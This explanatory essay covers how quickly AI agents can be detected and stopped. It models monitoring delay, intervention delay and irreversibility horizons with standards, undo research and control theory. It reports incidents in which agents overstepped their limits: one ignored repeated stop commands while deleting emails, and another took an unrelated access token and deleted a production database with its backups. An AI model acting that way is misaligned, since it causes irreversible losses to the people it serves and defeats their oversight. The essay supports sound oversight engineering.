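# Monitoring delay and intervention delay in the runtime control of AI agents

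## The control loop around an AI agent and its two delays

Runtime control means watching an AI agent while it works and changing, pausing or stopping what it does. It applies to agents already in use, after training and pre-release testing. A stop can come too late because someone noticed the problem late or because the stop took effect slowly. The damage looks the same in either case, but the two delays need different fixes.

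*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, reasons about it with some independence and acts towards a goal its user has set. Most current agents consist of a language model and a program that carries out the model's requests. The model writes each request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format, for example to search a mailbox or run a command on a server. A tool call is only text until the program runs it. The program then returns the result, which the model uses to write its next call.

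A monitor watches this cycle for trouble. It can be a second program that reads each tool call or a person looking at a screen. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated monitors that follow an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or refer the matter to a human. The agent, the monitor and the means of stopping the agent form a feedback loop like a thermostat's, in which the observed result of an action determines the next command and every step takes time.

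### Three incidents

Lovable is a Swedish company whose software builds web applications from a description in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues, whose taxonomy rests on 695 documented incidents, use it as an example of a failure that goes undetected, but their account combines two cases that the original reporting describes separately. They write that Lovable's agent inverted the logic of an access check and that more than 170 applications shipped with the flaw. The inverted check comes from a single education app that Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, examined in early 2026. In TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, Khan summarized the bug as "if you're a logged-in user, deny access", while strangers could get in. The app exposed 18,697 user records, according to *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026). The 170 applications come from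 a scan a year earlier, which Khan cited as background. In those applications, the rules that decide which rows of a database a visitor may read were missing or inadequate.

In the earlier case, Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, reports finding the problem on one Lovable-built site on 20 March 2025. By the next day Palmer and a colleague had scanned 1,645 applications, found the 170 with the problem, and emailed Lovable, which confirmed receipt on 24 March. On 14 April another engineer announced having "hacked" several sites from Lovable's own recommendation page. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, reported that it took 47 minutes to find home addresses, personal debts and secret access keys. On 24 April Lovable released a security scan, but it checked only whether access rules existed, not whether they were correct. Palmer saw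 no meaningful remedy by 29 May, 69 days after the email. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, so the statement's tone calls for some caution, but the dates are specific and Lovable publicly conceded that its security was "not yet where we want to be". Wang and colleagues classify the case as late detection, but it was also, and perhaps mainly, a case of slow response.

In the OpenClaw incident, the owner noticed the problem quickly but could not make the agent stop. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through a chat app. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox, as Goldman (2026) reported. The real inbox was so much larger that it triggered compaction, a step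 that shortens the conversation history to fit what the model can read at once. The shortened history no longer included the instruction to wait.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and a description of the screenshot. At 6:00 PM Yue asked what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. Yue then ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and terminated it there, as AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also records.

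Accounts of the damage vary. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, Wang and colleagues say that more than 200 emails were "irreversibly deleted", and the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete. The agent's notes in the screenshot describe moving messages to the trash, where they can usually be recovered for a while. The case is therefore good evidence that the stop failed, but weak evidence that the emails were permanently lost.

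The stop most likely failed because of how OpenClaw handles messages sent during a run. According to *Steering queue*, a page of OpenClaw's current documentation, such a message does not interrupt a tool call already under way. The program checks for waiting messages only when control returns to the model, and in some settings an ordinary message waits until the whole run has finished. Yue's commands may well have counted as ordinary messages. In a test version numbered for the day after Yue's post, OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run.

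At PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, an AI agent deleted the production data before anyone knew to intervene. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system. When it ran into a credential that did not match, it searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything. The volume held the live database and its backups, and a single call deleted both in nine seconds, with no confirmation step.

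Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. In Railway's later account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered the database with all its data. The deletion had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster.

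### From onset to effects stopped

A single time line can hold all of these events. It has seven timestamps.

```
t0         t1         t2         t3         t4         t5         t6
onset      evidence   monitor's  alarm      decision   command    effects
           recorded   verdict               to act     sent       stopped
|----------|----------|----------|----------|----------|----------|
|<-------------- D ------------->|<-------------- I ------------->|
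```

Onset is the moment or step at which the agent's behaviour first departs from what its principals authorised or intended. The monitoring delay, D, runs from onset to the alarm, so D = t3 − t0. It includes the time until the step appears in a log or on a screen, the time the monitor takes to reach a verdict, and any lag between the verdict and an alarm that a person or system can act on. If a monitor quickly scores a suspicious tool call at noon but reports it in an evening digest, D is still large.

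The intervention delay, I, runs from the alarm until the harmful effects stop (I = t6 − t3). It includes the time for a person or program to take in the alarm and decide, the time to find and use the control, and the time for the command to take effect. The last of these is easy to overlook. Yue had sent a command by 6:01 and the effects continued, and Lovable's security scan was an intervention that left the data exposed. The effects may also continue after the agent's run ends. In the Lovable case, the agent had finished its work long before, so halting it would have changed nothing.

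Separating D from I at the alarm is a convention. One could instead count a supervisor's deliberation as part of noticing the problem, which would move some minutes from I to D. The total delay, D + I = t6 − t0, would stay the same because t3 cancels, but D and I would each change. A comparison of two monitors or two stop buttons is therefore fair only if the alarm is placed at the same point for both. When one person both monitors and intervenes, as Yue did, the alarm is the moment of recognition, which has to be timed by its first visible sign.

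| Case | Onset | Alarm | Effects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 Lovable-built applications | No dates | 21 March 2025, email to Lovable | Not by 29 May 2025 |
| OpenClaw inbox | No time | 6:00 PM, first worried message | After 6:03 PM |
| PocketOS database | No time | Within ten minutes of the deletion | Deletion ran to completion in nine seconds |

None of the accounts gives a time for the onset. People send dated messages once they are alarmed, but the first wrong step is recorded only in a log, if at all. Incident reports therefore tend to give a lower bound on I and very little information about D, even for an incident that has become a standard example of late detection.

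Choosing the onset also takes judgement. For PocketOS, it could be the deletion call, which left nobody time to intervene, or the earlier step where the agent went outside its task by taking a token from an unrelated file. A monitor watching for the earlier step would have had more than nine seconds, though Crane's account does not give the exact time. For OpenClaw, the onset is the first deletion without approval. The compaction that dropped the instruction came earlier, but it was a cause of the misbehaviour rather than an instance of it.

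A false alarm is one raised when nothing is wrong, so it has no onset. A monitor that fires at the slightest oddity will have a short D but many false alarms. Waiting for more evidence avoids some false alarms but lengthens D. Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people it serves or miss critical failures. If a monitor misses a failure and nobody else notices it, D has no upper limit.

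Whether a total delay is too long depends on the irreversibility horizon, H, which is the time from onset until the harm can no longer be prevented or undone. Until late April 2026, a deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect at once, while a deletion in its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Someone who noticed the same deletion after ten minutes would now have nearly two days to reverse it. The change lengthened H without shortening the monitoring delay or the intervention delay.

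H also depends on which harm is being considered. Because Railway had offsite copies, the data were recoverable for longer than Crane had reason to believe. But on the Saturday morning after the deletion, customers were arriving to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Recovering the data later could not undo that disruption.

### Stopping once and correcting repeatedly

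So far "too late" has meant missing a deadline, which is the right test when the job is to stop an agent once. The stop is in time if D + I is less than H. Stopping a second before the deadline prevents the irreversible harm just as stopping an hour before it does, though the earlier stop may reduce the reversible damage.

In much supervision, a user instead watches an agent work, sends a correction, looks at the result and sends another. Current products let users both stop an agent and correct it. Replit's coding agent has a "Stop" button that interrupts the active turn and a "Steer now" option that moves a waiting message into it. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* for version 2026.9.2, users on supported connections can correct ongoing work without waiting for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to finish its response. The difference between stopping and correcting matters because a stop sent through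 a channel built for corrections has to wait as long as a correction would, which is probably what happened to Yue.

Repeated correction can fail even when no deadline is missed. Suppose an agent sets the number of servers behind a website, and a supervising program is meant to keep that number at 100. The count is currently 60, and each minute the program orders a change equal to the gap it measures. With an up-to-date reading, one order brings the count to 100 and it stays there. If the reading is one minute old, the program orders 40 more servers, still reads 60 a minute later and orders another 40. Minute by minute, the count runs 60, 100, 140, 140, 100, 60, 60, and the cycle repeats indefinitely, because each order corrects the gap that existed a minute earlier. If the program corrected only half the measured gap each time, the count would overshoot to 110 and then settle at 100, even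 with the same delay.

For this job, a correction is too late when the situation has changed so much since the observation that the correction pushes the wrong way. How much delay is too much depends on how fast and how strong the corrections are, so there is no fixed time limit. In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback, the delay margin is the largest extra delay a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. False alarms are also often less harmful here, because the next correction can reverse a mistaken one, whereas a mistaken stop throws away the rest of a sound run.

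Anyone who runs agents has a limited budget for making this loop faster. They can spend it on a monitor that raises the alarm earlier, which reduces D, or on a stop that takes effect sooner after the alarm, which reduces I. A second saved from either delay shortens the total by the same amount. The question is whether the two savings are equally useful in practice, for a single stop or for a run of corrections, and how a team could tell from its own measurements which delay to reduce first.

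## How long you have before an action cannot be undone

A single stop comes in time if the monitoring delay (D) and the intervention delay (I) together are shorter than the irreversibility horizon (H), or D + I < H. A team can measure D and I by timing its own monitor and stop button, but H is harder to determine because it depends on what the agent did, which system it acted on and which copies of the old state still exist. Engineers who design cars and chemical plants must satisfy the same inequality, and their standards resolve several points that are easy to get wrong with agents.

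### The same rule in cars and chemical plants

In ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, the deadline is the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The response has a detection interval and a reaction interval, which ends when the vehicle reaches a safe state. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the sum of these two intervals must be less than the fault-tolerant interval. The detection interval corresponds to D, the reaction interval to I, and the fault-tolerant interval to H.

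Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, calculated how quickly a self-driving car must recover if its steering fails in a bend. The wheels straighten and the car drifts out of its lane. In a tight expressway bend with a radius of 88 metres, taken at 50 km/h, it crosses the lane marking after 0.74 seconds. Once a command from the backup controller arrives, the car needs 0.5 seconds to respond and settle, about two thirds of the 0.74 seconds. Detecting the fault and switching to the backup must therefore take no more than 0.24 seconds. A gentler bend at 100 km/h leaves 0.49 seconds for detection and switching, but they set their target by the shortest case. Their backup controller runs in step with the main one and takes over within 10 milliseconds.

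Some faults leave no time to intervene. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) lists the safety goals of a BMW automated driving system. The system has 200 milliseconds to switch to its fallback after a failure, but 0 milliseconds to respond to a false deactivation of the driving function. No detector is that fast, so the design has to prevent false deactivations from happening.

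The delay in responding to software incidents can also be split into detection and reaction. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) does this for attacks on cars, measuring detection from the start of the attack and reaction from the incident report to the countermeasure. Starting software containers, one part of the reaction, took up to 1.71 seconds, about seven times the steering budget.

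IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in the process industries, uses the term process safety time. It runs from a failure in the plant or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The safety function, typically a sensor, a logic unit and a valve, must bring the plant to a safe state within that time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time available after an alarm from the distance to the limit and the speed of approach:

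time available = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) / rate of change

Assuming a gas compressor heats up by 4 °C a minute, an alarm at 80 °C would go off ten minutes before the compressor reached its design limit of 120 °C. Real rates change as a fault develops, so Akintoye and Harrow check the estimate against a simulation of the plant. In their simulations of three faults on a xylene recovery column, the time available was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends as the minimum for an operator to respond. They concluded that an alarm to an operator could not count as protection against those faults.

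Akintoye and Harrow start timing at the alarm, while the standard starts at the failure. Ed Marszal, a member of the IEC 61511 committee, discussed the confusion over the starting point on the Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast in January 2025. If a cooling pump fails, minutes may pass before the reactor is hot enough to trip the safety function, and the safety equipment cannot act during that time. Marszal said the next edition would therefore compare response times with a "maximum equipment response time", counted from the trip point. He usually allots ten seconds: one for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve. For a steam-temperature trip, PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) estimates 5 to 40 seconds for the sensor, up to 2 for logic and signal, and 9 to 18 for the valve, so the sensor can take longer than the valve.

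With agents, either starting point is sound as long as D and H share it.

The definitions also differ on when the interval ends. In EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an engineering users' association, it ends when the hazardous event occurs. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes IEC 61508-4, part of the general standard behind IEC 61511, in which the interval ends at the deadline for completing the action that prevents the event. The IEC 61508-4 definition is the better model for agents, because harm can appear long after it could have been prevented. A customer list sent to the wrong company may cause harm months later, even though nobody could have recalled it after the first minute.

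### The point of no return

That deadline has a formal definition. Let x(t) be the state of everything the agent can affect at time t after onset, if nobody intervenes. It covers files, backups and account balances, and also who has seen what. Let U be the set of interventions the operator can really use, such as ending the process, revoking a credential or restoring a copy. A state belongs to the recoverable set S if at least one intervention in U, taking effect in that state, would still prevent the harm or undo it. Then

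H = the first time t at which x(t) lies outside S.

The moment of leaving S is the point of no return. The definition refers to an intervention *taking effect*, so I includes the time the intervention needs to work. In the steering example, an engineer can include the half second of settling in I and compare the total with 0.74 seconds, or leave it out and compare the total with 0.24 seconds. Adding it to I and subtracting it from H would count it twice.

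Each intervention u has its own delay, I(u), and its own deadline, H(u). An intervention can prevent the harm only if D + I(u) < H(u), where D is the monitoring delay. Suppose an agent deletes a shop's database overnight, the alarm comes ten minutes later, and the shop needs the data to open ten hours after the deletion. Ending the process takes five seconds but helps only within the first nine seconds. Restoring a copy helps if it finishes within ten hours, but it takes thirty hours. Both interventions therefore fail. Comparing the five-second delay of the first with the ten-hour deadline of the second would wrongly suggest that there was plenty of time.

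S depends on the operator as much as on the agent. For example, a team can lengthen H without changing the agent by setting up a backup, which adds an intervention to U.

Classical planning, an older branch of AI, counts an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state, as *POLAR* (2026) describes. That definition ignores how long the sequence takes and who has permission to carry it out. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which a program can always roll back by deleting the later text, from the state of the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. H concerns the outside world, so rewinding the conversation does not lengthen H.

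### Estimating H for an action

A team can estimate H for its own system in five steps.

1. Name the harm and the onset. Lost data and a day of downtime have different deadlines even when the same tool call causes both.
2. List the interventions that would prevent or undo that harm, and who has the authority to use each.
3. For each intervention, find the event that ends its usefulness, such as the purge of a deleted volume, the settlement of a payment or another person's edit on top of the agent's.
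4. Measure the time from the action to that event. Contracts and documentation give a first figure, and a rehearsal on a copy of the system tests it.
5. Add the time between the onset and the action.

If the onset is the misuse of a credential and an irreversible deletion follows 40 seconds later, H is 40 seconds, not zero. Monitoring and intervention can prevent the deletion only within those 40 seconds.

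Rehearsal matters because the same action can have a different H on two machines. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) closed browser tabs that held unsaved text, then reopened them. This restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. The browsers ran under different test conditions, so the results can't be used to rank them, but nobody could have predicted them from the action's name alone.

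Tool descriptions are little help either. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tool calls. MCP has optional hints that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but Waghmare and Sufi point out that these give no indication of how long an undo remains possible. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 MCP tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they classed 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools with the help of AI suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels and 67 were more severe. These figures are not an error rate, because the sample favoured the classes in the middle of the scale and the review was not independent, but they suggest that first guesses at reversibility are more often too optimistic than too cautious.

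In a rehearsal, the tester also knows when the fault began, because they caused it. Incident reports about agents almost never record that time. Deciding when the interval ends takes more judgement. Jones and colleagues found that carmakers can record the time of a fault exactly but rely on subjective judgement for the start of the hazard. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, with a threshold fixed in advance. A team testing an agent could likewise decide beforehand what counts as the loss, such as the first database row missing from every copy.

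The table applies the procedure to some common actions. The times count from when the action executes and assume ordinary settings, which a team would replace with its own.

| Action | Available remedy | What ends it | H after execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | Restore the earlier version | Someone acts on the changed file, or the history is gone | Often days or longer |
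| Deleting a database that has separate backups | Restore a backup | The backup expires | The retention period, but zero for data newer than the backup |
| Deleting a database without separate backups | None, unless the host delays erasure | The deletion itself | Near zero |
| Sending an external e-mail | Cancel it while it is queued | Delivery | Near zero, or the length of the sending delay |
| Making a payment that settles later | Cancel it | The provider's cut-off | Up to hours or days |
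| Exporting data to an outside party | None | The first copy received | Near zero |

Sending e-mail, exporting data and deleting data without separate backups all have an H near zero once the call has run, so even a fast control that acts afterwards cannot prevent the harm. The team has to intervene during the lead time before the call or hold the call until a check has passed.

Partnership on AI classes financial transactions, deletions and messages together as irreversible. That is a reasonable default for a system nobody has examined, and Waghmare and Sufi's software likewise treats any call it does not recognise as irreversible. But this grouping is too coarse for setting a time budget. A payment that settles tomorrow may still be cancellable for hours, and Railway now allows 48 hours to undo a deletion.

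### What an undo restores

Several methods can remedy an action after it has happened. A snapshot is a copy of the state taken before the action. Soft deletion hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. A compensating transaction offsets an earlier action with a new one, such as a refund after a charge.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact restoration. First, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Second, the party responsible for the agent must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. Third, nobody outside can have seen the changed state or acted on it. PocketOS did not meet the second condition, because Railway held the copies that saved its data.

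Even when all three hold, an undo can cause new damage if other people have kept working. Waghmare and Sufi tested a case where an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph of it. Restoring the snapshot erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit in all four. When both edits touched the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. In that case, a clean automatic undo was possible only until the colleague's edit, even though the snapshot still existed afterward.

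Databases and version control gave similar results. In one test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also destroyed the new row. Because this returned the database to exactly its original state, a check that compared only the states before and after would have passed. In Git, a version-control program, the command for undoing the latest commit (a saved set of changes) removed a colleague's later commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The safer procedures checked for later changes and made no changes of their own if they found any. That protects other people's work, but it leaves the repair to a person, whose time then counts towards I.

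Snapshots also cover only some actions. In recordings of agents working on benchmark tasks, Waghmare and Sufi found 59 calls that appended text to a file, but only 15 met their conditions for a private snapshot. All 15 restored exactly in simulation.

Compensation also works on systems that the operator cannot copy. It comes from 1980s database research on the saga pattern, which divides a long job into steps and pairs each with an action that offsets it. *POLAR* describes two agent systems built on this idea. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the job, and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS groups actions into bounded transactions, uses a severity score to determine whether each transaction stands, and keeps a stack of executed steps for a separate undo agent. *POLAR*'s own method works out the recovery sequence before the action runs,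 so a reviewer can inspect it in advance, while the other two leave a record that a reviewer can audit only afterwards. A sequence known in advance is more useful for estimating H because the team can time it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares newer recovery systems by what each leaves unsolved. Planarian takes a snapshot of local state and records compensating actions for remote changes, which works only if those actions exist and succeed. ACRFence, tested as a prototype, logs irreversible effects so that an agent restored to an earlier point does not repeat them, such as by paying the same invoice twice. Someone must first identify those effects as irreversible. None of the systems compared removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached an outside service.

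*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) notes that restoring the world can also leave out-of-date statements in the agent's context. For example, the agent may try to use a folder it remembers creating, although the rollback removed it. Keeping some memory is still useful because without it the agent may repeat the mistake.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. A team should therefore assume its agent has no undo unless the team has built and tested one.

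### Reversible steps with an irreversible sum

Suppose an agent clearing storage space deletes an old backup. An engineer can still make a new one from the live database. Before anyone does, the agent deletes the live database, which the team's list still marks as recoverable from backup. No copy remains, although either deletion alone would have left one. In the formal terms above, S contains every state with at least one surviving copy, and the second deletion takes the system out of S.

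H therefore depends on both the action and the state in which it is taken, so a label fixed to the tool's name will sometimes be wrong. A program that tracks H has to recompute it after every step. Changes to recovery mechanisms need particular attention. Cutting a backup's retention from thirty days to one does no immediate harm and is easy to reverse, but it shortens H for every later deletion.

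In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) cite earlier work by Xie and colleagues on tool calls that are safe individually but harmful in sequence, because no step checks whether the previous one succeeded. For example, an agent might copy files to a new disk and then delete the originals. If the copying failed without an error message, the files are permanently lost. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that an early irreversible step limits the corrections available later, so the harm it does includes all its later effects.

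Disclosure can build up in the same way. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, and neither does fetching a web page. But a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site, so an agent that has read the file can leak it with the fetch. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore tracks the session. Once the agent has read data, the software treats any call that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. In the 29 recorded attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could trace to a specific action, this rule flagged all 29 actions, while a rule that looked only at whether a call reads or writes flagged 18. The first rule caught the other 11 only because it counts web fetches as a way to send data out.

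### When H is uncertain

A low percentile of H, the time before an action becomes irreversible, is a better planning figure than the mean, because the mean can be high even when some actions cannot be undone at all. Suppose nine in ten of an agent's deletions hit storage with a 48-hour undo and one in ten hits storage with none. The mean H is about 43 hours, but a team that detects and reverses mistakes within an hour would still lose the data in one case in ten. The 5th percentile of H is zero, which shows that speed alone will not prevent these losses. Once the team separates the two kinds of storage, it can rely on the undo for the first and check deletions from the second before they run.

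The older standards are at least as cautious. ISO 26262 defines its interval as a minimum, and EEMUA adds that the safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. For agents, a strict minimum is often zero, which is uninformative, so a low percentile is a workable substitute. The percentile should be lower when the harm is worse. A one-in-twenty chance may be acceptable for losing a draft, but not for losing a company's customer records.

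D and I also vary, so the team needs a high percentile for them. If the team chooses a time budget b such that D + I stays within b in 95% of cases and H is longer than b in 99%, the stop comes too late in at most 6%. This bound is the sum of the two failure rates, 5% and 1%, and it holds even if slow responses and short horizons tend to occur together, as they might on a night when few staff are on duty and an agent is running a large clean-up job.

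Process engineers often keep a further margin by requiring the response to take less than half of the process safety time. The margin allows for equipment slowing down with age, as valves stick and sensors foul. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, considers the figure of half somewhat arbitrary. It leaves room for the response time to grow by about 7% a year over ten years, a rate Dearden thinks disconcertingly high. Dearden would rather set the margin from repeated tests. Agent systems also slow down over time. A restore takes longer as the database grows, and a review queue lengthens as more people use the agent, so a delay measured at launch needs measuring again.

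Estimating a low percentile of H also takes more data than most teams have. A team needs 59 independent rehearsals to be 95% confident that the shortest H it observed is below the true 5th percentile. With five rehearsals, the chance is only 23%. A team with so few measurements is safer using the shortest period that a provider guarantees in writing.

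## Why only the total delay matters in the standard theory

The rule for a single stop, D + I < H, depends only on the sum of the monitoring delay (D) and the intervention delay (I). In the standard theory, the two delays are also interchangeable under repeated correction, though this is less obvious because repeated correction has no single deadline. The result holds for linear feedback loops, including those controlling harm that grows by itself, and for Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of making one decision after another. Each version rests on conditions that a real agent system may not meet.

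A correction loop has no separate alarm for each correction. Here, D is the age of the reading when the supervising program decides, and I is the time from that decision until the correction takes effect.

### One loop, one delay

Take the program that keeps a website at 100 servers, and suppose it now adjusts the number continuously instead of once a minute. Let x(t) be the number of servers above or below 100 at time t. The program orders changes at a rate of k times the gap it reads. Its reading is D minutes old, and each order takes I minutes to work. The change under way at time t therefore comes from an order given at t − I, which used a reading from t − I − D:

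dx/dt = −k · x(t − D − I)

Only the sum of the monitoring delay and the intervention delay appears in the equation. A three-minute-old reading with a control that takes effect instantly gives the same equation as an instant reading with a control that takes effect after three minutes, so the number of servers follows the same path if the starting history is the same.

Control engineers usually write this with the Laplace transform, which turns functions of time into functions of a variable s. A delay of τ then becomes multiplication by exp(−sτ), and two delays in a row multiply:

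exp(−sD) × exp(−sI) = exp(−s(D + I))

According to the course notes *Delay and delay margin*, an engineer can combine all the delays in a loop into one if every component is linear and time-invariant. Linear means doubling the input doubles the response. Time-invariant means the same input has the same effect whenever it arrives.

To see how much total delay a loop tolerates, imagine the gap swinging up and down. The correction should push against each swing. Mirkin, in *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10*, shows that a delay leaves the size of an oscillation unchanged but makes it lag by an angle ωτ, where ω is its frequency in radians per unit of time. With enough lag, the correction pushes in the same direction as the swing and enlarges it. The critical place to check is the crossover frequency, where one trip around the loop returns an oscillation at its original size.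 The phase margin is the extra lag at that frequency that would bring the correction into step with the swing. A lag of ωτ uses up the whole phase margin when

delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency

with the phase margin in radians. Mirkin attaches three conditions to the formula. The loop must be stable before the extra delay, it must have only one crossover frequency, and it must shrink very fast oscillations.

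Without delay, the server loop has the transfer function L(s) = k/s. Its gain at frequency ω is k/ω, which equals 1 at the crossover frequency, ω = k. Dividing by s makes the correction lag by a quarter cycle. At a lag of half a cycle the correction would reinforce the error, so the delay must add less than another quarter cycle, or π/2 radians. A delay of T adds kT radians at the crossover frequency, so the delay margin is π/(2k). If k is 0.5 per minute, the total delay must stay below about 3.1 minutes. A loop with D = 2 minutes and I = 1 minute is stable, and adding a minute to either delay makes it unstable.

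A loop tolerates less delay when its correction is stronger. Mirkin compares two loops that both have a phase margin of 135 degrees. The loop with a crossover frequency of 0.1 radians per second has a delay margin of 23.6 seconds, and the loop with a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second has a delay margin of 0.236 seconds. In an exercise in *Delay and delay margin*, making the correction ten times stronger cuts the delay margin from 3.49 to 0.296 seconds. A team that can shorten neither delay can therefore sometimes restore stability by correcting more gently, although recovery will then be slower.

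A loop just inside its delay margin is stable but of little use, because its oscillations take a long time to die out. As a rule of thumb, Mirkin recommends a phase margin of 45 to 60 degrees. The server loop has a phase margin of 90 degrees without delay, so under this rule the total delay should be at most a third to a half of the delay margin, or 1.0 to 1.6 minutes at k = 0.5.

In unusual cases, a loop can be stable at a delay longer than its delay margin. One of Mirkin's examples is stable with no delay, unstable with a delay of 1, stable again at 5 and unstable at 11. This can happen only in a loop with several crossover frequencies. For such a loop, a successful test at one long delay does not show that shorter delays are safe.

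### Harm that grows by itself

The gap in the server example stays the same if nobody acts, but other kinds of harm grow. For example, an agent might write a false entry into a shared knowledge base, where other agents copy it and each copy becomes a source for more copies. If the harm grows at a rate p times its current size, it increases as exp(pt) and doubles every (ln 2)/p minutes.

For a single stop, the outcome again depends only on the sum of the two delays. Harm that doubles every ten minutes is eight times its original size after thirty minutes, whether the team spent twenty minutes noticing the problem and ten stopping it or the other way round. This assumes that the alarm alone does not slow the growth.

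When harm is growing, repeated correction can tolerate only a limited delay, however well the controller is tuned. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that the delay a linear, time-invariant controller can be designed to tolerate, called the achievable delay margin, is finite if and only if the plant (the system being controlled) has a nonzero unstable pole. A real unstable pole at p corresponds to a component that grows as exp(pt), as the copied entry does, and the delay margin of a plant with such a pole cannot exceed 2/p.

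With a ten-minute doubling time, p is 0.0693 per minute and the limit on total delay is about 29 minutes. For any doubling time, the limit is about 2.9 doublings, during which uncorrected harm grows 7.4-fold. The team therefore has less than three minutes for monitoring and intervention together if errors double every minute, and nearly three days if they double every day.

The ceiling exists because the correction must be strong enough to outpace the growth but weak enough to tolerate the delay. Suppose the program reduces harm at a rate k times the harm it measures. To outpace the growth, k must be greater than the growth rate p. If k is twice p, the longest tolerable delay in the ten-minute case is 8.7 minutes. As k is lowered towards p, this limit approaches 14.4 minutes, or 1/p. A program that also responds to how fast the harm is changing can tolerate delays approaching 29 minutes.

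Middleton and Miller's proof replaces the delay with a simpler function that also shifts an oscillation without changing its size. This function has a zero, a value of s at which the function equals 0. As the delay it represents increases, the zero moves until it meets the unstable pole and cancels it. The growth then no longer appears in the signal that travels around the loop, so no controller can act on it. The loop must therefore become unstable before the zero reaches the pole. At the frequency where the loop becomes unstable, a true delay of at most 2/p produces the same lag and so also makes the loop unstable.

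The formula applies to a plant with one input and one measured output, whose response to oscillations fades to zero as their frequency rises. The controller's rule must stay the same over time, and it must work without knowing the delay. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) defines the problem as requiring a single controller to stabilise the plant for every delay from zero up to the limit. A controller built for one known, constant delay can do better with a predictor, a model that estimates the state the plant will be in when a command takes effect. Middleton and Miller cite work showing that controllers whose rule varies periodically can tolerate any delay.

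Even where all the conditions hold, 2/p is better for ruling out designs than for setting a target. A controller can come arbitrarily close to 2/p if the plant has exactly one unstable pole and no zeros in the right half of the complex plane. But Middleton and Miller warn that the controller they use to show this may react badly to disturbances and small modelling errors, and is "not intended as a practical controller".

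A right-half-plane zero lowers the limit on tolerable delay. A system with one real zero of this kind initially responds in the wrong direction, as a clean-up job might if it began by sending every other agent a notice that repeats the false entry. If the zero is at z, where z is greater than p, the limit falls to 2/p − 2/z. When z is twice p, the limit falls from 29 minutes to 14, and as z approaches p, it approaches zero. In a numerical example by Ringh and colleagues, with p = 0.1081 and z = 10, the limit is about 18.3 time units instead of 18.5.

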